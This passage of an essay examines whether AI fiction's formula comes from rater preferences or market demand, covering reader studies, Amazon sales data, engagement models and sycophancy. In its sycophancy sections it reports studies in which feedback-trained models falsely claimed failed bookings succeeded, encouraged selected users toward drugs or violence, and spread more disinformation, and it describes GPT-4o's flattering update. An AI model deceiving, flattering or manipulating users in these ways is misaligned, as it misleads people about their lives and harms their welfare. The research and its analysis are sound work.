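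Alexander's version adds that the model has limited capacity and the raters have little training. Such a model can learn a few easy tricks, like twenty or thirty impressive words and a rule for pairing them. The tricks work on inexperienced readers and irritate people who have seen them too often, which is roughly how Alexander defines bad taste. He compares them to the rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals in children's art. He doesn't conclude that experienced readers enjoy art more, and says his daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything.

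Both accounts are hypotheses about training that neither writer observed. R1 is also an odd example of a small model, since it has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

To test the hypotheses, researchers could train copies of one base model on the choices of different judges, such as casual readers, professional writers and another language model, and count the eyeball kicks in each copy's writing as training went on. If nostalgebraist is right, the kicks will multiply when judges score passages for literary quality. If Alexander is right, they will multiply most when the judges are casual readers or small models. If a copy trained only to imitate examples used just as many, that would be evidence against both explanations.

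Testing whether readers get tired of the style would require a separate experiment. One group would read a single story by a model, another would read twenty, ending with that same story, and both would rate that story. If the second group liked it just as much, experienced readers must dislike the style for some other reason.

### Blind tests with readers

In the best-known early test, which Porter and Machery (2024) describe in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, people read poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT and did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In a second experiment, readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find simple poems easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for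 machine-generated incoherence.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the readers could both be right, since a banal poem can be pleasant on first reading. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared experts with other readers and tested both prompted and fine-tuned models. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

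The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows roughly how often each group chose the AI passage.

| | Experts: closer to the author's style | Experts: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
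| Model with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The figures in the first row are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which divide the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time, so they were further from unanimous than the ratio suggests.

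The first row partly fits Alexander's account. Experts clearly disliked the ordinary models' prose and general readers slightly preferred it, so training on experts' choices would push a model away from this style, while training on general readers' choices would push it further into it. However, general readers don't seem to have preferred the prose for its eyeball kicks. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon analyse the reasons judges gave in a closely related comparison. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organization and clarity, which eyeball kicks don't provide, whereas experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. Casual readers may have liked the prose because it was easy to read, as Porter and Machery suggested about the poems.

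General readers also barely agreed with one another about which passage was better written. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who each pick the AI passage half the time would agree in 54 per cent of cases at a score of 0.08 and in about 70 per cent at 0.41. A trick that reliably impressed untrained readers should have produced more agreement.

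Clichés also don't explain most of the experts' dislike. The more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect.

The second row is evidence against the idea that preference training has already found what ordinary readers like best. The AI's share rose from 57 to 70 per cent with extra training to imitate an author, which should not have happened if the default style were already their favourite. The comparison is imperfect because readers never compared the two kinds of AI passage directly and the fine-tuned models covered fewer authors. But it suggests that the default style comes from how developers train models for general use, and that readers would happily accept something else.

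Passages of 450 words are too short for anyone to get tired of a style. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes a longer test, in which avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from books. Because both versions tell the same story, the differences are mostly in the prose. Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements during close reading. When they read for immersion, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which could be due to chance.

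The automatic judges, including language models, all preferred the AI translations. Developers sometimes use language models in place of human raters, as in some of OLMo's preference data, so training can reward a style even if readers don't like it.

### What people ask models to write

People who want fiction from a chatbot rarely ask for just "a story". In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to publication in return for free access. About 34 per cent of the conversations involved fiction, broadly defined to include role-play. Of these, 49 per cent were fan fiction and 27 per cent were sexually explicit, and some were both.

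A few enthusiasts dominate these figures. Two per cent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share from 34 to 7.1 per cent. The service was also free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content.

These users wanted something much closer to the commercial formula than to the lighthouse. They often asked for romance, vampires, time travel and happy endings, and they repeated their requests. One person requested dozens of nearly identical stories about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. Another restarted the same scene from a video game thousands of times. Among the heaviest users, 69 per cent of fiction requests were close repeats of earlier ones.

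Gupta and colleagues think many of these people enjoyed variations on a favourite story, much as some listeners replay the same audiobook. But someone may also repeat a request because the first answer was poor. The user with the video-game scene often started again several times before building on one of the replies, and so seems to have been looking for a good version.

The median opening request was 103 words long. At that length, the user has usually chosen the characters and much of the plot, and the model supplies the dialogue and prose. So a default plot about a lighthouse would hardly ever appear, but default habits of style still could.

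The requests may also help explain why the default is so gentle. If training does steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, as Hamilton and Mimno speculated, it discourages two of the most popular kinds of request in this sample, fan fiction and explicit stories. Romance publishers are free to sell explicit scenes, so the difference between the two formulas would then come partly from the developers' rules and be weaker evidence about raters' tastes.

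When a story's opening does point to a commercial genre, models seem to follow its formula closely. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese web fiction using the method of the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, who broke folk tales down into 31 recurring plot functions, such as a villain's crime or the hero's departure. They adapted these into 34 functions based on 100 popular web novels. Propp's magical helper, for example, became the "golden finger", anything that gives the hero an extraordinary advantage.

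They then had three models each continue a passage five times and labelled the functions in the results. The five continuations from ByteDance's Doubao used only two sequences of functions, which differed in a single step. In both, the hero meets a helper and gains a new power, which is also standard in the human novels. The models generally tended to write battles, another staple of the genre.

In this case the model's formula is close to the one readers pay for, though the model may follow it more rigidly than human writers do. Ma and colleagues say that human writers vary the pattern more, but they didn't ask any to continue the same passage. The passage may also have made a fight more likely, since in part of it a man hides from a masked stranger.

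Ma and colleagues blame the repetition on the models' failure to understand plot functions. They cite a small test in which the best models identified only 36 per cent of the functions. This is weak evidence, because a novelist who had never seen this list of functions might also do badly and still write varied plots.

### What sells on Amazon

Monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that more than half of 2025 releases contained AI text and that people read these books less than others.

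*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* looks more closely at fiction. Its researchers ran an AI-detection program, Pangram, on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, then matched them to daily sales. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if the program flagged more than 25 per cent of it. (They left out books that hardly sold at all.)

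| | No AI text | Light AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of sales, up to 90 days after release | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue, same period | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |

On average, books with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies in their launch period as books with none. They also made up only 10 per cent of the top twentieth of books by early sales.

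AI books' share of the sample's sales has been growing, however, from almost none in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't mean that the average AI book had caught up. AI books are newer on average, and books tend to sell best soon after release, so a single recent quarter overstates how well they sell relative to other books.

Books that are mostly AI sell worst relative to their number. Those with more than 50 per cent AI text made up 15.0 per cent of titles but only 7.9 per cent of sales, while those with between 25 and 50 per cent made up 5.0 per cent of titles and 4.2 per cent of sales. Readers may dislike large amounts of AI prose, or authors who write more of a book themselves may also take more care over its plot and cover. Reimers and Waldfogel find that differences between authors explain most of the gap in readership between AI books and others,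 so the sales gap is weak evidence against the prose itself.

A few AI books sold extremely well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. The researchers also cite a New York Times report about a romance author, identified as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 per novel. A writer can make up for weak demand by producing more books, but a model can't raise its score in preference training by producing more answers, because each answer is judged in its own comparison.

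The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five existing books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0 per cent of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI books, 37.7 per cent in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1 per cent in a sample of award-winning and nominated fiction. Among the AI books, those with more of these phrases tended to earn more.

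One of the phrases is "The question circled his mind like a vulture", which attaches an abstraction to a concrete image, much as nostalgebraist's examples do. An occasional eyeball kick evidently doesn't stop a book from selling. But overlapping phrases don't show that the plots are alike, and the authors presumably chose the premises. A best-selling AI romance about a billionaire would show that a model can write the market's formula when asked, but it would provide very little evidence about the model's own formula.

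Estimates of how much readers have gained from the surge in books have fallen sharply. In an early version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. A later version put the increase at 7 per cent in 2025, and the current version describes it as modest.

### What sales show when buyers don't know

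None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text. This is useful in one respect, because it makes the market something like a blind test. Buyers' views about AI can't have affected their choices much unless they suspected that a book contained AI text.

Sales are still a poor measure of whether people liked the text. As with hits on fan fiction, readers may have chosen the books mainly for their descriptions and named tropes. The sales data also don't separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited reading. A more informative measure would be how many readers finished each book and went on to another by the same author, which Amazon has the data to work out.

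The detection program may also have missed some of the best AI books. An earlier version caught 97 per cent of the ordinary AI passages in the experiment with the 50 authors, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, which readers liked much better. The newer version may do better, but the study would count any fine-tuned novels it missed as having no AI text. It would then underestimate how well AI fiction can sell.

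The effect of requiring sellers to disclose AI use is hard to predict. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people told that the poems were written by an AI rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities than people told that they were written by a human, regardless of who had actually written them. But *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, found no reliable difference. Average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. A label on a shop page could have a larger effect than either experiment suggests, because it would put some people off before they started reading.

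People who dislike AI art in principle may already be enjoying it without knowing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online quiz on Alexander's blog in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated. AI-generated pictures made up 47 per cent of the favourites named by the people most hostile to AI art, compared with 60 per cent for those most favourable to it. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Chen and colleagues found the same link in Porter and Machery's data on poems.

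Some readers use "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of best-selling non-fiction and found that in 4.4 per cent of them the reviewer suspected the book was AI-generated. Some of these reviewers had concrete evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies, but others only complained that the writing was generic. The book that attracted the most suspicion still had an average rating of 4.1 stars.

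### Rater approval and market approval

The two kinds of approval have at least two things in common:

- Both tend to reward text that is easy to follow, at least when the judges are not experts.

- Both depend on who is choosing. Expert raters would train a different model from casual ones, just as heavy romance readers support different books from the public at large.

They also differ in ways that could lead to different formulas:

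- **Timing.** Raters compare whole answers, while buyers commit before reading and then decide whether to continue.
- **Length.** Raters usually judge something short and complete, which favours a neat ending. Apps and subscription services earn more when the story keeps going.
- **Genre.** Buyers choose a genre before they judge the book. A rater may have to judge a story for which the user specified no genre at all.
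- **Content rules.** Developers restrict some of the material that fiction customers want most.
- **Volume.** Two hundred books with a few hundred buyers each can support an author, while an answer that loses its comparison earns nothing.
- **Knowledge of the author.** Raters generally know that they are judging a machine's work. Many people buying AI novels do not.

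## Does approval measure what readers and users value?

Neither a sale nor a win in a preference comparison shows whether a story did its reader any good. A formula might be exactly what people want, or it might hold their attention while giving them little they would choose on reflection. Literary critics were debating this long before Amazon began tracking how many pages people read.

### The quarrel over popular fiction

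In *Fiction and the Reading Public* (1932), the English critic Q. D. Leavis compared reading bestsellers to a drug habit. She thought people who spent their evenings reading easy fantasies would cope worse with their own lives. Leavis sent a questionnaire to popular novelists but not to their readers, so she had better evidence about how the books came to be written than about their effects.

The German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer went further in "The Culture Industry", a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947). They argued that films, radio and magazines were all alike, and that the differences between products mostly served to sort customers into groups. Studios said they supplied what the public wanted, but Adorno and Horkheimer replied that the industry had taught the public to want it. They also thought the industry never delivered the pleasure it promised.

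If they are right, approval is no defence of formula fiction, because the industry produced the approval. A recommender that learns from choices it helped shape is a small example of the circularity they had in mind. But their argument makes it hard to say what could show that people value something, because if neither buying a book nor praising it counts as evidence, only the critic's own taste is left.

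For *Reading the Romance* (1984), the American scholar Janice Radway studied romance readers in a Midwestern town she called Smithton. The readers were customers of a bookshop clerk she called Dot, who reviewed new romances in a newsletter, and many of them relied on Dot's advice. Forty-two women filled in Radway's questionnaire, and sixteen took part in longer interviews. Most were married and had children.

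The women valued the act of reading as well as the stories. Everyone else in their households expected their attention, and a book gave them an hour to themselves. The stories offered some of the care they spent the day giving to others, because the heroine ends up with a man who turns out to be tender. They also said they learned about history and distant places. They were selective and disliked cruel heroes and weak heroines, and some checked the last pages before buying to make sure the ending was happy.

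This is good evidence that people can still want a formula after reflecting on it. The women had thought about their reading and could explain it, and they still wanted the happy ending every time. But they also bought romances that disappointed them, so sales figures would overstate how much they liked some books.

Radway was less sure than the readers she studied that the books were good for them. She saw their reading as a mild protest against a life spent looking after other people. But the stories suggested that an ordinary marriage would meet a woman's needs if she learned to understand her husband. A woman who got her comfort from novels might also have less reason to ask for it at home. Radway could not tell which effect was stronger. Her sample was also small, and Dot had influenced the readers' tastes.

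### When more engagement means less welfare

Radway's readers endorsed their habit, but people often say they spend more time on something than they want to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their analogy, a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips can't tell whether the guest who emptied it wants more chips or wants the bowl put somewhere else.

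The model splits a person into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and counts only the thoughtful self's satisfaction as welfare. Applied to a microdrama, it has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an episode while the viewer still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else the viewer could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each episode, that the thoughtful self wants another.
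- p is the chance that an episode pulls the impulsive self straight into the next one, whatever the thoughtful self wants.

On average, the viewer watches 1 ÷ (1 − q) episodes before the thoughtful self has had enough. The impulsive self then adds another p ÷ (1 − p). These extra episodes are worth nothing to the thoughtful self and still cost W each, so

expected episodes = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

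expected welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p).

If the expected welfare is negative, the viewer never starts.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. Without cliffhangers, p is 0, and the viewer watches ten episodes and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the producer adds cliffhangers. In the third column, the cliffhangers only keep the viewer watching. In the last column, they also make the episodes more exciting, so v rises to 1.5 + 0.4p.

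| p | Expected episodes | Welfare if cliffhangers only compel | Welfare if they also entertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the viewer stays away) | 0 | 0 |

When cliffhangers keep people watching without entertaining them, each increase in p raises viewing and lowers welfare until p passes five-sixths, when the viewer quits the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of compulsion that maximizes viewing leaves the viewer with exactly zero welfare. When cliffhangers also entertain, a moderate number benefits the viewer, and welfare peaks at a p of 0.5. But viewing keeps rising well beyond that point, to almost 19 episodes, where welfare has again fallen to zero.

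A company that sees only how many episodes people watch can't tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose the average rises from ten to eleven. If purely compulsive cliffhangers caused the increase, welfare fell from 5 to 4. If better writing made people want one more episode, welfare rose to 5.5. Even a company that cared only about its viewers' welfare would face this problem, whereas Adorno and Horkheimer blamed the industry's interests.

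The model assumes that people can predict how many episodes they will watch once they start. A newcomer who expects to watch ten will start even when p is 0.9, and will then watch 19 on average.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of gap on Twitter, now called X. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

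Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm selects their tweets. Yet participants wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18 standard deviations). Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations).

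Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The selected tweets were happier and less angry, but the new ranking mostly dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences may be closer to what people endorse, but they can still be partisan. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A fiction app could run a similar test by asking readers the next day which serials they were glad to have read.

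There is a theory about microdramas but little data. Chan (2026), in *Is China's $7 Billion AI Microdrama Addiction Machine the Future of Hollywood?*, summarizes a model of how viewers, algorithms, creators and platforms affect one another. A viewing session normally ends because people tire of repetition or the programme finishes. Minute-long episodes with cliffhangers make an ending less likely to stop viewers. Generative AI could delay boredom, because producers can supply new characters and settings for a familiar plot before viewers lose interest in it. Meanwhile, viewing data improve the recommendations, producers repeat whatever held attention, and the revenue pays for more microdramas of the same kind.

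This is a model, and Chan calls the effect of generative AI a hypothesis that needs testing on real viewing data. Chan suggests that platforms pause before the next episode and show its price in real money. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, both changes would lower p by giving the thoughtful self a chance to decide.

ChinaFile says that when watching microdramas, "two hours are gone before you notice", but some viewers may not want help cutting back. Judy Huang, an art teacher interviewed for *China's microdramas go big with racy plot lines* (2026), happily admits to being addicted and says the format is perfect for people with stressful lives. Radway's readers said similar things about romances.

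### The flattering GPT-4o

A chatbot can win approval by telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Researchers call this sycophancy. It became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

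OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

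OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for some time. The company overrode its expert testers' doubts because users in its A/B test seemed to like the update. In its first notice about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

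Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This is valuable evidence because the developer itself reports that relying on approval went wrong. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update made several changes at once. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

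### Training on simulated audiences

The cause is easier to isolate with small models and simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or turn violent. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to play down the risks to users who were considering something harmful.

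The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such answers, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to give them. It is more surprising that this happened even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A model that can tell users apart could give each of the magazine's groups its favourite story, but it could also tailor flattery to each user. Using paid raters somewhat reduces this risk, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

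Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did not reduce the harm much. Having another model filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced the lie with a tactic that was harder to detect, asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Standard tests of sycophancy often detected no change, and detected none in the version with 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues tested no real users, so their study shows what this kind of training can produce but provides little evidence of how often it happens in real products.

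In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty personas, who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions. One method also trained them on the audience's reasons for its choices. Another model checked new messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the audience's reasons.

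| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

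Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The most alarming number in the paper's abstract is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which represents an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training.

The winning messages mostly won without lying. Qwen's trained posts beat the originals 57.5 per cent of the time, a gain of 7.5 points over an even split. About 3 per cent more of its posts contained disinformation. Even if disinformation had turned each of those from an even chance into a certain win, it would explain only about 1.6 points of the gain. Some of the errors were also small, such as a trained post that reported 80 deaths when the source article said at least 78. Dishonesty seems to be more a by-product of learning to be vivid and specific than the main technique.

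El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's pitches 56.2 per cent of the time. So the pitches that appealed to simulated customers also appealed to human ones, at least for shopping.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers now test for sycophancy, and their newer models do better on some measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A developer that measured only flattery could make such responses too common without noticing.

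*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models (2.0, 2.5 and 3.0) and found that sycophancy became less common but did more damage to the truthfulness of the answer when it occurred. Responses to prompts that sought praise averaged 3.27 for sycophancy, compared with 1.72 for prompts that proposed something unethical. This may be because developers have worked harder on refusing dangerous requests than on resisting requests for praise. Simple system-level guardrails reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, so developers can easily change much of this behaviour.

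A model's sycophancy also depends on whether people use it through a website or an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both. One measure pairs prompts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they are right is probably flattering at least one of them. Most researchers use APIs because they are easier to automate, so their scores may not describe what ordinary users see.

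These scores don't measure how sycophancy affects people. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in a March 2026 *Science* paper cited by *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and more dependent on the AI. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers more highly. Radway had similarly worried that comfort from a book might relieve people of the need to sort out problems at home.

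### What carries over from fiction to character

The analogy is best supported for flattery. Chapters and answers that feel good both win quick approval, but retention figures and thumbs-up ratings don't measure whether the person was glad of the chapter or answer a week later.

Reassurance also appeals to both romance readers and chatbot users, but it is more dangerous in a chatbot because it can mislead users about their own lives. A chatbot might wrongly tell a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, whereas a novel's happy ending isn't about the reader's life. Radway's readers could want every novel to end happily and still want a doctor who told them the truth. So a preference for comforting fiction is no reason to think that people want comforting advice, even if they reward it in the moment.

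The closest chatbot equivalent of a cliffhanger would be a habit of prolonging the conversation, but training on raters' judgments of finished answers does little to encourage it. The incentive arises when a company measures how much people use the product. OpenAI's A/B tests include usage patterns, so a model that prolongs conversations could have an advantage in the launch decision even if nobody trained it to do so. The incentive is still weaker than for an app that charges by the episode, because extra use by a flat-fee subscriber raises the company's computing costs but not its revenue. OpenAI has since added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

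The analogy is weakest where developers train on something other than approval. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness, safety, and adherence to the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Developers can check whether a booking went through, so a reward for accurate reports would have penalized the false confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment. No such check exists when someone asks whether their poem is good. Written principles can cover that case, but a person or another model still has to judge whether the answer follows them, and that judge may also favor flattery.

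OpenAI already had a Model Spec that discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the balance between the signals matters as much as having them. Suppose a frank answer about the poem scores 7 on principles and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up 30 per cent of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 6.4 to 6.2. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 6.6 to 6.2. Training magnifies small differences in reward, so this seemingly minor adjustment could turn a mostly frank model into a mostly flattering one.

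## Can a system be optimized for preferences and stay varied?

Writers on Archive of Our Own get constant feedback, and Jing and colleagues found that it mostly favours familiar stories. Yet the site has stories for extremely narrow tastes. Writers tag their work with its characters, relationships, tropes and warnings, and volunteers link tags that mean the same thing. Readers can require some tags and exclude others, so a reader can look for a finished story in which Sherlock Holmes runs a bakery and nobody dies.

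The tags may keep the site varied by helping strange stories reach the few people who want them. Or the site may stay varied because its writers are unpaid, so they lose no income by writing for very few readers.

Paid fiction also splits into narrow subgenres. In LitRPG, characters gain levels and skills as in a video game. The genre developed largely on free web-fiction sites and now sells on Kindle Unlimited, and it has its own offshoots, including one in which the hero is the dungeon. Payment evidently doesn't prevent this splitting, but it limits how small a subgenre can be. If 500 subscribers finish a 300-page novel, the author earns about $645 at Kindle Unlimited's June 2025 rate. That may be too little for a professional, though a hobbyist might be delighted to have 500 readers.

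Matching probably lets a small subgenre find its readers, and the absence of payment probably lets it survive with very few of them. The evidence for this is thin because Jing and colleagues studied no commercial site, so their data can't separate the effect of matching from that of the absence of payment. A better test would compare how varied new stories were before and after a site began paying authors, with its tags unchanged.

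Tags also make the archive varied without making each person's reading varied, because a reader can always filter for the same thing, such as stories about bakeries.

### Learning each user's taste

A chatbot user can ask for a bakery too, but the raters' pooled preferences still influence whatever the request leaves open. One response is to hire better raters, such as editors or literary scouts. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has long experimented with AI writing, thinks this would fail because people with good taste also disagree, so a model trained on their pooled choices would still be optimized for a lowest common denominator. Gwern argues that the model should learn the taste of the person using it.

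This argument gets stronger as optimization intensifies. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of a story is the sum of a quality that everyone agrees on and a personal taste, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the reader's average gain when a system picks the best of several stories.

| Stories to choose from | System knows only the shared quality | System also knows the reader's taste | Difference |
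|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 1.60 |

If personal taste had only a tenth of the variance of shared quality, the difference at 10,000 stories would shrink to about 0.2. Developers therefore need to know how much of the variation in their ratings reflects differences between people. Gwern asked the developer of a major image generator, who had no idea.

The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment barely agreed about which passages were better written, which could mean that their tastes differed or that they chose carelessly. Showing each reader the same pairs again a week later would help to distinguish these explanations and to identify stable preferences, the only ones worth learning.

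In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern combines personalization with intensive search, in which a model generates many candidates and ranks them. One proposal is for the model to interview users, asking the questions that would reveal the most about them. Gwern's evidence is personal experience of writing with these models, not a controlled comparison.

Tuning a model to each user could also make flattery worse, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. A developer could reduce this risk by personalizing fiction but not advice. For example, a user's enjoyment of novels about misunderstood geniuses shouldn't lead the model to tell them they are one. But the developer would have to keep ratings for stories separate from ratings for advice.

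The other risk is that each person's reading becomes narrower. Training can magnify one reader's mild preferences just as it does a population's, so someone who slightly prefers romances to ghost stories might get almost nothing but romances. Different readers would get different stories, but each would get less variety, much like Spotify's podcast listeners.

### Rewarding unusual answers

Developers can also change preference training to favour good answers that are unusual. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used data from a Reddit forum where several people write stories for the same prompt and others vote on them. They trained models on pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated stories, as in ordinary DPO, but gave a pair more weight when its higher-rated story differed more from the other stories for that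 prompt, in meaning, style or both. For each prompt, the lowest weight is 0 and the average is 1, so four stories might have weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5.

The method works best with many stories per prompt. When the researchers used at most four, quality fell, perhaps because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 solved the problem but reduced the added variety.

Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. Against an ordinary DPO model trained on the same stories, they chose the new model's set 62 per cent of the time and the other set 26 per cent. The DPO comparison is the fairer test of the weighting, since even the ordinary DPO model was more varied than GPT-4o on the automatic measures, probably because the Reddit stories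 were varied. But the evaluators barely agreed with one another in the DPO comparison, so the difference can't have been very obvious.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers the training compares:

1. The model writes many answers to the same request.
2. A reward model scores them, and the researchers set aside a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.
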